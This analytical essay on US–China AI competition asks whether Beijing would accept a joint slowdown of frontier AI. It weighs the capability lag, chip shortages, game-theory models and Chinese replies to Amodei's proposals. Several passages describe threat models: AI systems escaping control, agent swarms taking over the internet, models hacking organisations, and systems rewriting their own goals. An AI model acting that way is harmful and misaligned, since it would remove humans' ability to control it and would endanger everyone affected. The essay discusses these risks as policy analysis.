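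The shortage of money is ambiguous in the same way. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to double their spending on AI infrastructure to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. That would still leave China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, and revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of the spending. Foreign investors have mostly left. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of China's venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Liang says DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models", which suggests that he would train them if he had the money. So Alexander may be wrong to treat China's calm about its lag as a sign of disbelief, because a country that can't afford to go faster gains little by panicking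 in public.

A better test is how companies and the government choose when frontier AI conflicts with their other goals. The companies have chosen frontier AI, renting Nvidia chips abroad and running down their cash. The government has more often chosen its other goals. It reportedly wants 80% of the chips in its data-centre network to be domestic, although the best foreign chips would train models faster, and it plans to spend far less than the companies. Most plausibly, Chinese companies are racing as fast as their money and chips allow, while the government encourages them without organising a race of its own.

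*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but warns that American talk of a race could push it into one. The paper cites the lack of secrecy and technology controls like those around nuclear weapons as evidence that no such race exists. The travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and the draft export rules suggest that Beijing has begun to move toward such measures.

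### What a limit on training would cost

If the government isn't racing, it would lose little at first from a limit on training. A cap at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the October export draft, would be about five times the size of the largest Chinese training runs, by Epoch AI's estimate. If companies tripled the size of their largest run every year, they would reach the cap in about a year and a half. Even then, factories and ministries would still have years of work adapting existing models to their needs, and the AI Plus targets would not change. The companies would lose more than the government, because they have borrowed and spent on the assumption that their models will keep improving.

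A limit on frontier AI might still hurt growth if today's models aren't good enough. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in April 2025 that large models had a "significant gap" to close before they could be real production tools. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent that could run a whole warehouse or design a new battery would be worth far more than one that drafts emails. China would give up more of the growth from these more capable agents the longer the limit lasted.

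If China is racing to build stronger AI models, or starts to, it would accept a limit only if the limit were worth more to it than the growth, military power and influence it expects from those models. Military power and influence depend on how China compares with its rivals, so China would lose much less of both if the limit also held back the United States. But a more productive factory benefits China whatever American factories do, so China would lose some growth even under a joint limit.

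## Would a shared slowdown help the country that is behind?

For most of 2026 the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones. A country that is behind gains most when only its rival slows down. Limits on both countries could stop the leader from pulling away, but they could also keep the follower in second place, so it is disputed whether the follower should welcome a joint slowdown.

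### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. American companies built every model that led the index in that time.

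Epoch later estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites that estimate, says the lag could grow to nine months because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies are making their models harder to copy.

Other testers get similar results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, with the gap widening. The Decoder adds that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six.

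The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only for cyberattack skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and doesn't claim that open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed American models made in April 2026.

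Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with a difference of 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic one. But on the index that Tom's Hardware quotes, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a difference of 28%.

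A gap expressed as a percentage depends heavily on the test. If most strong models can answer most of the questions, their scores bunch together, even though the few questions that only the newest model can answer may matter most. A time lag is easier to compare across tests, and most of the estimates fall between four and nine months.

The lag also fluctuates as new models come out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By mid-September new American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chinese leaders could have formed quite different views of whether China was catching up from the July and September rankings.

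The gap in chips is much wider. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026 (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

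McGuire and Anthropic both want tighter export controls. Their figures count only what China produces, but Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips that they have bought, rented or smuggled. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which is still a very large advantage but far less than 50 to 1.

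Epoch's data show how China has stayed within months of the frontier with so few chips. The American company xAI used about 3.5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. That was almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1, released a month earlier, yet the two models scored about the same on Epoch's index. R1's training in step-by-step reasoning may account for part of its score, so the comparison may somewhat overstate DeepSeek's efficiency.

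### Four possible outcomes

Each country can slow down or keep going, which gives four outcomes. If extinction plays no part in the decision, they look like this from Beijing:

| Outcome | China's position against the United States | Growth from stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States slows | The gap narrows, and China may overtake | China keeps it |
| Both slow | The gap stays roughly the same | Both countries lose some |
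| Neither slows | China stays behind, and the gap may widen or close | China keeps it |
| Only China slows | The gap widens | China loses some |

A slowdown by China alone is almost certainly the worst of these. China would give up growth and fall further behind, and it would gain little, because Beijing can protect jobs and censor chatbots without limiting training.

China would do best if the United States alone slowed down. It could narrow the gap and still get all the growth that stronger models bring. American companies would also be slower to build the hacking tools that worry China's security minister.

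It is harder to tell whether Beijing would prefer a joint slowdown to a continued race. Even a joint limit would reduce China's growth somewhat, so to make up for that it would have to leave China in a better position against the United States than a race would. Whether it did would depend on how the gap between the two countries would change in a race.

### What happens when only the leader slows

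If American companies slowed down, China would benefit less than the table suggests, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research, leaks and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

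If a shared slowdown required American companies to use fewer chips, or to stop using AI to do AI research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they instead finished their models as usual but waited another six months to release them publicly, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them. The gap might then stay the same or even grow.

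Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this dependence mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already worked out. Each month it absorbs a fixed share of the gap, so it learns from the leader quickly when it is far behind and slowly when it has nearly caught up.

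Suppose the follower is 100 steps behind when the leader stops. In a simplified version of Gan's equations, it might advance 3.4 steps a month through its own research and another 13.2 by learning from the leader. At that combined speed, it would catch up in six months. But once the gap has shrunk to 50 steps, the follower has only half as much left to learn, so its speed drops from 16.6 steps a month to 10. Near the end, with almost nothing left to copy, it advances little more than 3.4 steps a month. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the original six-month lag.

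In the full model, where progress speeds up as AI helps with research, the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader and also needs 12 months to catch up. But catching up might not be enough to win. If the leader paused for three years while the follower kept going, the follower would overtake it after a year but then have nobody to copy. The leader, having kept adding chips during its pause, would still be the first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, about three and a half months after restarting.

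These numbers are assumed or calculated, not measured. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the follower's settings to reproduce them. The equations then give 81%, but that result is sensitive to the starting lag. If the follower still needed 12 months to catch up, the simplified version would give 94% for a starting lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight. The leader and follower are generic countries, although their starting gap happens to resemble the one Epoch measured between the United States and China.

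The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without Gan's equations. If both are right, an American slowdown would still be China's best outcome, but it would have to be long for China to overtake the United States.

### How slowing together could help the follower

A country that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in ability if progress speeds up. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, creates this danger. According to thezvi, Kimi K3 lagged by less time than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now".

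In Gan's scenario, a lag that looks harmless at the start could become a very large gap in capability. The leader starts with AI that automates programming for AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in only three. By the same equations, a country six months behind on the same path would have covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finished.

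Unequal access to chips would make the acceleration more uneven. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better training methods sooner. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as models take over more of the research, and wants the United States and its allies to use it to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese official who took that plan seriously would have a good reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a race, even without fearing extinction.

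A joint slowdown might also give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up, but a single year would do little for them. Nvidia would keep improving too, and the forecast for 2027 already shows Huawei falling further behind. China also can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and it has no access to the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A ten-year slowdown could help much more if Chinese chipmakers solved these problems in the meantime.

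Whether a slowdown helped China would also depend on what it limited. If both countries froze their models at today's level of ability, China would stay half a year behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If they instead capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, American companies would have to cut back, since xAI already passed that limit with Grok 3. Chinese companies would still be well below it and could keep scaling up, so China could catch up even though the same cap applied to both countries.

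That cap would still leave American companies with some advantages. They could run thousands of smaller experiments on their spare chips and get more out of each permitted operation. A follower would want the agreement to limit research computing too, but the leader would have good reason to leave it out.

### How it could keep China in second place

If China agreed to a freeze at today's level of ability, it would be formally accepting an American lead that would otherwise be temporary. If American export controls also stayed in place, China would gain nothing that helped it catch up later, and American companies would restart after the freeze with better models and far more chips.

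Chinese strategists have made this argument about weapons. McGuire writes that leading military thinkers in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe that concessions to the United States in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire is sure that Beijing would see any limit on China's AI as a form of arms control.

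McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear American reprisals for cheating. He cites the only official US–China talks on AI safety under Biden, held in 2024. He writes that the US sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

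McGuire helped run American policy at the time, so he is well informed but not neutral. But a country short of chips would naturally raise export controls first, even if it were willing to discuss limits afterwards. One meeting in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and before AI systems had hacked any companies by themselves, is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a serious offer to limit American models as well as Chinese ones.

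His remedy is for Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24 and catching up looks hopeless. He thinks Beijing would then welcome even modest limits on American AI. This part of his argument is quite plausible, because if Chinese leaders expected the gap to triple, they would benefit from freezing it at its present size.

But a country that expects its lead to triple has less reason to offer that deal. McGuire admits that China would have little leverage in such talks. The United States might still want a slowdown for its own reasons, such as fear of losing control of its systems, but it wouldn't have to concede much to get China's consent.

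The pressure also risks convincing Beijing of the opposite. Chinese leaders who believed that Washington was trying to keep them permanently behind would probably see a proposed freeze as part of the same effort. They might put more money into domestic chips and wait. The trailing country's attitude to a freeze therefore depends on whether it expects to do better under a freeze or by continuing to race, and people in Beijing may well disagree about that.

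### A model of when a follower would pause

Fear of losing control can change this calculation, even for a country that wants to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide once whether to race or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

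- The capability gap is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. A larger gap makes the frontrunner more likely to win.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm that both countries suffer if the winner's system escapes control. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost can be higher than that.
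- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the countries are about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more uncertain they are, the less a given lead guarantees victory.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain. A country that pauses takes no such risk and can still win, though it is less likely to if its rival is racing. "Pausing" in this model is therefore closer to developing AI slowly and carefully than to stopping altogether.

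The countries can end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, losing control would be so costly that both pause.
- In Trust, each country would pause if the other did, but would race if the other raced.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.

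Less at stake in winning makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does more uncertainty about the technology. Which world the countries are in depends on two thresholds for each of them. If *p* is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, *W* the winner's advantage and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control, the laggard will pause when the cost of uncontrolled AI is at least:

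- W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1, if the frontrunner pauses;
- s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1, if the frontrunner races.

*B* measures how much speed a country gains by racing. It equals (1 − s) divided by the technological uncertainty.

To see what this means for a follower, let China be the laggard, with a 20% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is 0.2, one of the values Roussel and colleagues use. Since *s* is 0.85, *B* is 0.75. The thresholds come out at about 1.8 if the United States pauses and 4.1 if it races. This table shows how much China can expect from each outcome when losing control costs 1, which is low, and when it costs 5:

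| Outcome | Cost of losing control = 1 | Cost of losing control = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States pauses | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Both pause | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither pauses | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Only China pauses | −0.03 | −0.57 |

For example, if China races while the United States pauses, China's chance of winning rises from 20% to 34.6%. Winning has an 85% chance of being worth 1 and a 15% chance of being worth −1, so it is worth 0.7 on average. A 34.6% chance of winning is therefore worth about 0.24.

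When the cost is low, China does better by racing whatever the United States does. As one would expect for a follower, its best outcome is for the United States to pause alone, and its second best is a joint pause. But China would not keep to a joint pause voluntarily, because racing would raise its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.24. If the United States also put the cost at 1, it would pause even with China racing, since it could probably win without taking the risk. The two countries would then be in Subversion.

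When the cost is high, China prefers to pause whatever the United States does, though only slightly if the United States races. If both countries saw the cost as high, they would be in Safe Harmony. At costs between 1.8 and 4.1, China would pause if the United States paused and race if it raced.

The model also gives a reason to doubt McGuire's plan, because a bigger American lead makes China harder to persuade. If the two countries were level, China would join an American pause once the cost of losing control reached about 0.8, compared with 1.8 in the example. A country that is behind also gains proportionally more from cutting corners, which would raise its chance of winning from 20% to almost 35%, compared with 50% to 68% for a country that was level. The model leaves out American reprisals, and McGuire would answer that fear of them makes a weak China more cautious.

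### When losing power is the catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues allow costs above 1 because they have human extinction and the collapse of civilisation in mind. A ruling party could also arrive at a high figure because it fears losing power. If a runaway system would end Communist rule within a month, China's leaders might consider that five times as bad as technological supremacy would be good, even if engineers later regained control and nobody died. In the model, they would then pause.

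This conclusion holds only if losing the race is much less dangerous for the Party than losing control of AI. In the example, a safe American victory is worth 0 to China and a loss of control is worth −5. But some Chinese leaders may think that American supremacy would bring the Party down as well. They would then see every outcome except a safe Chinese victory as equally disastrous, and would choose whatever made that victory most likely. Racing raises its probability from 20% to 29% if the United States pauses, and from 11% to 17% if the United States races, so these leaders would race however bad they thought losing power would be.

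It also matters whose system Chinese leaders fear. In the model, an escaped American system would hurt China as much as a Chinese one. If only a Chinese system could bring down the Party, staying out of the race would remove the danger rather than just reduce it, and the threshold for pausing while the United States raced would fall from 4.1 to about 2.1. But Chinese leaders have shown little sign of such a fear.

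Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium easier to reach. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters by researchers, a US executive order and the creation of safety institutes in several countries. Nearly all of it comes from outside China, so we can't tell from it how much harm Chinese leaders would expect from uncontrolled AI.

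The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but DeepSeek may want to build stronger AI even when the Politburo would rather wait, and a provincial government may help it. Each country chooses only once, so the model can't show China joining a pause to gain time and leaving when its chips improve. Roussel and colleagues list both simplifications as subjects for further work. Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The algebra isn't wrong for those reasons, but as the example shows, the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

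### What a joint pause is worth without a catastrophe

The second part of Gan's paper calculates what each country gains when both pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the rival is worth 4, which they split equally unless one gets ahead in secret. With an equal split, each has 3 to lose. If both race, each spends 0.8 on development and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything they have to lose, so each can expect 60% of 3, minus 0.8, which is 1.0. If both pause, the risk falls to 10% and the spending to 0.2, so each can expect 2.5.

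The pause is worth 1.5 to each country, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan makes clear that these values are invented, so the proportions aren't evidence about the real world, but they show where the benefit comes from in a model of this kind. Without the catastrophe, only the saving of 0.6 remains, and the cost of the two countries monitoring each other would have to come out of that.

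Removing the risk of catastrophe would also increase the temptation to cheat. When Gan's formula includes that risk, a country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gains 0.7 more than it would by keeping its promise. Without the risk, it gains 1.4 more, because there is no chance that its own system will destroy what it has won.

Part of the 0.9 could remain even if we set existential risk aside, because Gan's definition of catastrophe includes any catastrophic failure or loss of control, even one that threatened only the Party.

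The 0.6 may also be too generous. Gan counts what AI development costs but has no separate term for the growth that better models would bring. Alibaba might save tens of billions of yuan by cancelling data centres, but it would also lose the customers it was building them for. Beijing could well see the cancellations as a net loss, because China would lose whatever those customers would have produced.

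Gan also assumes that a race would leave each country with half of the strategic control, just as a pause would. Under this assumption, pausing does not weaken the follower's position, but sceptics in Beijing would dispute that. Control is worth 4 in total, so each percentage point is worth 0.04. If China expected to gain more than 15 points by racing, that would outweigh the 0.6 it saved by pausing, and it should refuse to pause.

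If China instead expected the race to cut its share from 50% to 30%, the pause would protect control worth 0.8, in addition to the 0.6 in savings. The total of 1.4 is almost as much as in Gan's original example, even though this version assumes no risk of catastrophe. A follower that expects to be left behind can therefore have a strong selfish interest in a joint slowdown. Chinese companies' trouble getting chips gives Beijing some reason to expect to be left behind, while successes such as Kimi K3 encourage it to keep racing.

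## How has China answered calls to slow down?

Chinese leaders warned several times in 2026 that people could lose control of AI. But when the heads of American AI companies proposed slowing down, most replies from China were hostile. State newspapers objected to a plan that would have widened the American lead, while some academic advisers objected to holding back AI development at all. Senior officials said little about how fast AI should advance.

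### Warnings before September

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made an unusually direct Chinese case for slowing down. In February the state newspaper China Daily ran excerpts from his interview with a People's Daily commentator, which the Macau Post Daily reprinted. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026) presents Zeng's argument that people may be unable to understand or control a superintelligence, in which case a small mismatch between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. Developers now teach models human values partly by having people rate their answers, and Zeng doubts that this would work on a superintelligence. He would rather "slow down a bit" and make the technology safe than risk an irreversible outcome.

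Zeng is much less worried about ordinary harms such as privacy leaks and disinformation. He thinks developers can deal with these by attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. His argument for slowing down therefore depends on existential risk and doesn't support the idea that China has other reasons to slow down.

China Daily noted that the views in the interview were not necessarily its own. The interview's publication shows that a Chinese scientist could argue for caution about superintelligence in the state press, but not that the government agreed with him. Zeng also said that the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. Chinese officials could accept that principle and still expect the United States to act first.

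In June Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that he warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with technology. Slowing the technology would also close that gap, but Li asked for better rules.

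In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a remark the Center for American Progress cited as a sign of worry about American laboratories. That same month, he also encouraged the spread of AI in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he presented a new international AI organisation, WAICO, as a milestone and again promoted open-source AI as a public good. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. It aims to help countries in the Global South build AI infrastructure and skills.

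### What Amodei asked for

In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

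The essay's second proposal would have made that cooperation harder to get. Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Stan reports that he also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He believed that over three to five years the measures would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times report.

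Suppose China starts six months behind the United States. American companies agree to work at two-thirds of their present speed for three years, while chip controls cut Chinese companies to half of theirs. The Americans would make 24 months' worth of progress at today's pace and the Chinese 18, so the gap would double to 12 months' worth. China would have lost growth and fallen further behind, even though both countries had slowed down.

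Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help making frontier AI safe while restricting China's access to the chips needed to build it. Amodei could answer that the restrictions make a slowdown safe for democracies. That may persuade people in Washington, but it gives China no reason to take part.

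The American government hadn't adopted his plan either. On 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", Mint reports. So Beijing was responding to a company's chief executive, and Washington had not offered to limit American AI if China did the same.

### The replies in September

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and were in nobody's interest, and that all parties should work together. In his published remarks, he condemned how Amodei wrote about China but took no position on whether AI should develop more slowly.

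The Commerce Ministry may not have replied to the essay. Stan reported that the ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry had said almost the same thing on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. It was responding to American security agencies, which had accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "distilling" American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones) on an industrial scale. The ministry called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly on computing power. Its statement is good evidence of how it sees American restrictions, but doesn't mention slowing AI.

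State newspapers were harsher than the diplomats. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said its real purpose was to hold back China's development and exclude China from global governance. The editorial added that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, the danger Amodei had described.

China Daily followed on 14 September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had backed the slowdown, and called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three men's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The same editorial urged China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and recommended the AI safety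 talks that the two governments were planning.

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-weight models and would benefit from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes more valuable if people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations.

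Xiang objects to the terms of the plan, and Amodei's own words support that objection. Xiao and Liu attack Amodei's motives, which is a weaker argument because a company can profit from a warning that is also correct. Liu seems to have recognised this, since he also said people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a less hostile answer at a press conference in Shanghai that week. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he thought American developers might see risks that Chinese developers could not, because the Americans had so much more computing power. He suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its dangers.

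Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed with part of this, telling The Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. But Chinese companies can learn that a dangerous model is possible without building one, by reading what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their models hacking other organisations and by testing their own models for early signs of the same behaviour. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would earn more if Chinese developers took Xu's advice.

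### The safety framework of 14 September

On the same day that Guo criticised fearmongering, China published an updated version of its AI safety governance framework, which an official standards body had drafted under the guidance of the CAC. The framework says AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which Amodei had given as a reason for caution. It says the question of whether the technology's speed and direction might go beyond human expectations and control "demands attention and vigilance". It also warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale.

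The framework makes it hard to argue that Beijing regards the whole subject as an American invention. The drafters almost certainly included recursive self-improvement before they had seen Amodei's essay, because a standards document takes more than a weekend to write. But the framework calls for attention and vigilance, which is much weaker than calling for a limit. Officials could comply by monitoring research without ever stopping any of it.

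Firmer measures could still follow, just as a voluntary standard followed the AI Plus plan's vague phrase about employment risks. If the same happened with recursive self-improvement, companies might have to report when AI systems were doing a large share of their AI research. Those reports would give officials some of the information needed to set a limit.

The passage does not reveal whether the drafters feared for humanity or only for order in China.

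### "Development is paramount"

Amodei and Altman both returned to the subject on 30 November. In his new essay, Amodei proposed five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities.

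Two days later, several of China's best-known AI advisers discussed these ideas at a forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the debate. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Taken literally, his position rules out slowing AI to protect jobs or maintain censorship, as well as to prevent a catastrophe.

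Gao did make an exception: he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Depending on how regulators defined such systems, this could cover very little or a large part of frontier research. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that learns twice as fast but keeps the goals its developers chose. A rule about design limits might apply to it, but a rule about goals would not. Amodei's speed limit would almost certainly apply, because one AI system is building another. Both men would restrict some kinds of AI development, but Gao's restrictions would leave most companies free to train larger models.

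Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should determine how fast AI develops. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules, and he wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. His comparison supports more delay than he may have intended, because aviation regulators collect accident reports and also make manufacturers prove that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, which can take years.

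Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who moderated the debate, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's exception, because a regulator who restricts only the systems that rewrite their own goals needs to identify them early. If developers can't do that, the restriction will come too late. Incident reports have the same weakness, since a company can only report an incident after it has happened.

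DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue thought recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but that stronger controls on how models behave might be a better response than slowing AI down. Those controls would need to work even on a model whose abilities surprise its developers.

### Have Chinese companies held back any models?

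American companies say they have delayed some work. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Faisal. The company wanted to protect its model weights better, clean up some training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its work, "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and six weeks is short compared with a lead of six or seven months.

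Mint reports that senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure. At the Shanghai conference in July, the heads of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing model weights, although there were already reports that Beijing might limit exports of the best models. If officials don't object to companies giving their models away, they probably aren't demanding that companies train new ones more slowly.

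Beijing has also backed away from at least one rule that would have delayed developers. Early Chinese models, like foreign ones, were trained on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, officials drafted a rule requiring every source of training data to comply with China's information controls. Training new models without the wider internet would have set companies back by months, and the rule did not take effect in that form. Chinese developers still face more regulations than the foreign competitors they are trying to match, as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) notes.

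Chip shortages are a better-documented threat to Chinese training schedules than caution is. Moonshot, for example, warned about losing its overseas chips. If Kimi K3's successor is late, we couldn't infer from the delay alone whether Moonshot or the government had become more careful.

It's impossible to tell from public statements whether any Chinese company has delayed a frontier model for safety reasons. A company that discovered a dangerous ability might withhold the model without explaining why, and the CAC could delay a chatbot's registration for months without announcing it. A government order would be clear evidence if it stopped a company from training or releasing a model until the model passed tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, which could give regulators the power to issue such orders.

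### Three ways to read the answers

China's replies could mean that it opposes slowing AI on any terms, that it opposes only a slowdown that would keep it behind, or that it is bargaining in public for a better offer. One way to tell which is to ask what objections would remain if Washington dropped its chip controls and offered equal limits on both countries.

Gao would still object, since he opposes restrictions that hinder development whoever proposes them. Gong might not, because he objects to company bosses setting the pace and could accept a slowdown that two governments based on evidence. The forum is therefore the best evidence for the view that China rejects slowing down in itself, but even there Gao wanted to restrict some systems. Gao and Gong are also advisers whom the Politburo can ignore, not leaders of China as the title of Kanchwala's article suggests.

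Most of the September replies fit the second reading better. Xiang, Global Times and China Daily all objected that the plan would preserve or widen the American lead, an objection that would be much weaker if the limits were equal. The same is true of the Commerce Ministry's complaint about computing power, assuming the ministry would apply it to a slowdown. Xu's advice also fits, because he wanted Chinese companies to speed up until they reached the American level. But if American companies kept moving ahead, his position could become an excuse for never slowing down.

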